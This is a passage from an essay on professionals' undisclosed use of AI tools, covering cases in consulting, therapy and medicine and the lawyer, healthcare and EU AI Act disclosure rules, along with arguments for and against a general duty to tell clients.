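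The missing disclosure only partly explains the department's overtrust, because the department had every reference and could have checked them. It seems to have taken the firm's name as a guarantee that somebody else had. The firm's process certainly failed, but it is less clear whether its performance did, because the department said that the recommendations still stood. A recommendation in a badly sourced report can be sound, but readers then need other reasons to believe it. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* also raises the question of why clients should pay a consultancy for work they could get from a language model. One answer is that they pay for the checking, which this client did not get.

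In the third case, nobody found a mistake in the advice. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported on Declan, a man in Los Angeles whose therapist accidentally shared his screen during a video session. Declan saw the therapist type what Declan had just said into ChatGPT and then choose from its answers. He had relied on the therapist to listen, think about what he heard and keep it private, and without the accident he would have seen no sign that the therapist was using ChatGPT.

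Declan's loss of trust mainly concerned purpose, because his therapist had shared his private remarks with a company without his agreement and hidden this from him. It also concerned process, because he wrongly believed the therapist was coming up with the replies. The replies may well have been helpful, but that would not have addressed his complaint.

The fourth case involves many more people and no known harm. Lohr (2026), in *Have a thorny medical question?*, reports that executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, met the leaders of OpenEvidence in 2025 and learned that a third of Mount Sinai's 9,000 doctors were already regular users. OpenEvidence knew this from its own records, but Mount Sinai had not noticed. Patients could have seen at most a doctor looking at a phone. They were relying on their doctors, and perhaps on the hospital to know how those doctors worked.

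Nothing suggests that these doctors gave worse advice, and they may have given better advice. But patients can't assume that a large hospital knows which tools its doctors use, and so can vouch for those tools. Gizmodo also reports that pharmaceutical advertisements partly fund OpenEvidence, which leaves its purpose open to question but doesn't show that the advertisements affect its answers.

### Which cases come to light

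The Mount Sinai case is unusual because the AI use became public without an error or an accident. Most hidden use that helps a client goes undetected. If the doctor in the calf example had missed the clot until her software suggested it, her patient would have praised her, and no newspaper would have reported the software's role.

Documented cases prove that clients sometimes trust an expert and a tool too much, but they can't show how often this happens, or whether clients would be better off if experts stopped using AI. Suppose that hidden AI use in a profession improves 600 pieces of advice and spoils 200, and that one in 50 of the spoiled pieces becomes public but none of the improved ones do. The public would hear about four failures, the same four it would hear about if AI had improved none.

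Documented cases also can't show which profession uses AI worst. The State Bar of Texas's *Ask a Human 4* refers to hundreds of American lawyers and firms sanctioned for misusing AI. Carelessness may explain some of these sanctions, but lawyers also file their work with a court, where opposing lawyers are paid to find fault with it. Therapists work in private, and Declan's was exposed only by a mistake with a screen. If therapists misused AI as often as lawyers do, far fewer cases would become public.

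The cases provide detail about how trust failed. In the two with invented sources, a simple check by the expert would have prevented the harm.

### What the rules require

Lawyers' professional rules come closest to basing disclosure on whether AI mattered to the client. In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association advises lawyers to tell clients about generative AI if clients ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision in their case, but does not require lawyers to disclose every use. Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. The Texas ethics committee's Opinion 705, which Ezel summarises, adds that lawyers who use such tools must understand them, including their tendency to produce false information, which should improve the lawyers' advice. Neither opinion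 requires lawyers to tell clients how often their tools are wrong.

American states have gone further in healthcare, but they differ on when AI use must be disclosed. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A doctor who reads the AI's draft, even carelessly, can send it under her own name without mentioning AI. Texas has required practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires notice of AI use in treatment by the day treatment begins, except in emergencies. In Illinois, therapists have needed written consent since August 2025 to use AI to support their work on sessions they record or transcribe.

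Under the Texas rules, the man with the swollen calf would learn that his doctor used AI, but not what it suggested, whether she agreed, or how accurate she and the AI are together.

British patients may learn even less about the use of AI in their care. According to King's College London, the health service must inform patients if AI processes their personal data, but for most tools a notice on a website is enough. Doctors must make sure patients know when software is recording a consultation. Patients have no general right to opt out of AI in their care, although a majority want one.

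Lucau and colleagues treat the transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act as one means of helping people match their trust to what AI can do. These duties apply from 2 August 2026 and mainly concern people who deal with AI directly or see its output. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility. A doctor who consults a chatbot and then speaks to her patient in her own words falls outside both rules.

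Article 26 is closer to the client's situation. It requires organisations to inform people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. These include systems that grade students, so students would have to be told if their professor used one. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are, but in the instructions for the organisation that uses the system, not in anything the client receives. For AI in products such as medical devices, those requirements start on 2 August 2028.

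### The dispute over a general duty to disclose

In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a specialist in medical data compared AI to sutures. He argued that surgeons do not ask a patient's permission for each type of thread and should not have to use a worse one because the patient prefers it. Physicians in the groups worried that disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to their own paperwork. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* likewise notes that doctors have never needed permission to use a technology for diagnosis or treatment.

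The comparison with sutures is a better argument against requiring doctors to ask permission to use AI than against requiring them to disclose it, because a surgeon can tell a patient which thread she will use without letting him choose it. Thread also doesn't influence the diagnosis. If software leads a doctor to change her diagnosis, its role is closer to a colleague's, and many patients would expect to be told that she had consulted a colleague.

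The same specialist made a stronger argument when he asked whether a doctor on call at night should have to disclose that she looked something up, since the greater danger may be that she doesn't look. If patients think less of doctors who mention AI, requiring them to mention it gives them a reason to avoid tools that would help. The skilled experts in the market experiment avoided a decision aid for much the same reason. A clinic could weaken this incentive by telling all its patients in advance which tools its doctors use, so that doctors don't have to disclose each search.

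General notices of AI use become uninformative as that use spreads. When 72% of physicians use AI for something, a patient who reads that his clinic "may use AI" learns very little, and he will learn nothing once all of them do. He may also stop reading such notices, as people do with privacy policies, and then miss one that matters.

Defenders of disclosure reply that patients have a right to know what shaped the advice, whether or not it helps them judge its accuracy. Patient advocates in the focus groups wanted disclosure especially for diagnoses and treatment plans. *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* gives the example of a system that recommends care partly based on the cost of a hospital stay. If the doctor accepts its suggestions without question, the patient still makes the final decision, but his options have been narrowed to fit someone else's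 budget, and he can't object to that unless he knows about it.

This reply is convincing where the tool affected an important decision or serves someone else's interests. It is much weaker for a spell checker. A duty to disclose only the uses that matter, like the American Bar Association's, therefore seems better than a duty to disclose everything. Its weakness is that the expert decides what matters. Most of the researchers who had not disclosed their AI use thought it too minor to mention, and Declan's therapist might have said the same.

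The Patients Association, a charity, proposes a public list of approved AI tools that explains what each one does, what it has been tested for and what its limits are. A patient could consult the list without relying on his doctor's judgement or asking anyone's permission, but only if he knew which tool his doctor used. He could learn from it how well the tool performed in tests, but not how well his doctor uses it.
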